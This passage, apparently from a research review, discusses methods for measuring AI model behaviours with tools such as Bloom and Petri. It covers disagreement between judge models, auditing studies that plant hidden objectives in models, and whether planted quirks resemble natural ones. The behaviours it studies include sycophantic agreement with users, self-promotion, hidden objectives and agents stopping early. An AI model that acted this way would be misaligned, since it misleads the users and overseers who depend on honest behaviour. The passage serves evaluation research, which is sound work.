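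Separating two models is easier than judging one conversation, because much of the judge's random error averages out. But a judge that separates two models may still report the wrong rate for each. Nobody knows how often an ordinary model shows most of the behaviours being judged, and the reported rate depends on the judge. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), three judges checked the same 28,402 responses for inappropriate agreement with the user. One flagged 42.1% and the others 32.2% and 30.6%, with kappas between 0.39 and 0.52. Comparisons can still hold when the rates differ this much. All three judges agreed on the direction of the difference between responses that people had preferred and ones they had rejected.

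A tool like Bloom can also miss a behaviour because its test conversations fail to bring it out. For a quirk in which the model became increasingly peppy, models instructed to show the quirk differed from ordinary models by about 6 points when most models played the user, but by only about 1 point when GPT-5 did. Running the tool on models with a known behaviour can reveal this kind of miss, but labelled conversations can't, because they test only whether the judge recognises a behaviour that has already appeared.

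Auditing studies make the search harder because the investigators aren't told what to look for. One team plants a hidden objective or behaviour in a model, other people or AI agents try to identify it, and the result is how many succeed. Bloom's ten quirks came from Anthropic's work on auditing agents, but a Bloom user already knows which behaviour to look for. Anthropic has a separate tool, Petri, for exploring a model without such a specific target. The developers suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure it.

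If nine of ten auditing teams find the same planted objective, that is good evidence that people can find it, but the result covers only one objective. An audit also needs some models with nothing planted in them, for the same reason that a metric needs benign edits.

### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

A hidden instruction can make a model show a quirk in most conversations, whereas a natural tendency may appear only rarely. If an ordinary model shows a behaviour in 1% of conversations, there is a 61% chance that a set of 50 will contain no examples. Bloom's success with nine quirks is therefore better evidence that it can detect frequent behaviours than rare ones. Training a behaviour into a model removes the need for an instruction, but the trainers still choose the behaviour and its strength.

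Self-promotion appeared naturally in one model and on instruction in another, which allows a rare direct comparison. Bloom gave the two models similar scores, and reading the conversations confirmed that both promoted themselves. In this case, at least, Bloom detected the natural behaviour about as readily as the planted behaviour.

Evidence is mixed on whether planted errors written by models resemble those written by people. According to Gharsallah and colleagues, *BUMP* used only human-written errors because model-written ones differed systematically from them. In their own test, evaluators usually had no preference between the two. But two sets of errors can look equally convincing to a reader and still differ in how easily a judge detects them, as the two sets of edits in *MAWILE* did.

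Testers can at least check that the types of failure they plant also occur naturally. *Time to REFLECT* collected ordinary runs of research agents and tried to match each failure to a category in its list. Even after this check, planted examples may still be easier to notice than natural ones. Mohammadi's judge, for example, caught planted early stops far more often than natural ones.

A better comparison would use natural cases that people have confirmed by reading the conversations. Researchers could plant the same behaviour at several strengths, make the planted and natural versions equally frequent, and measure how often the judge catches each. They would also need to find some of the natural cases without the judge, for instance by reading conversations at random, because otherwise the comparison would leave out the natural cases that the judge had missed.
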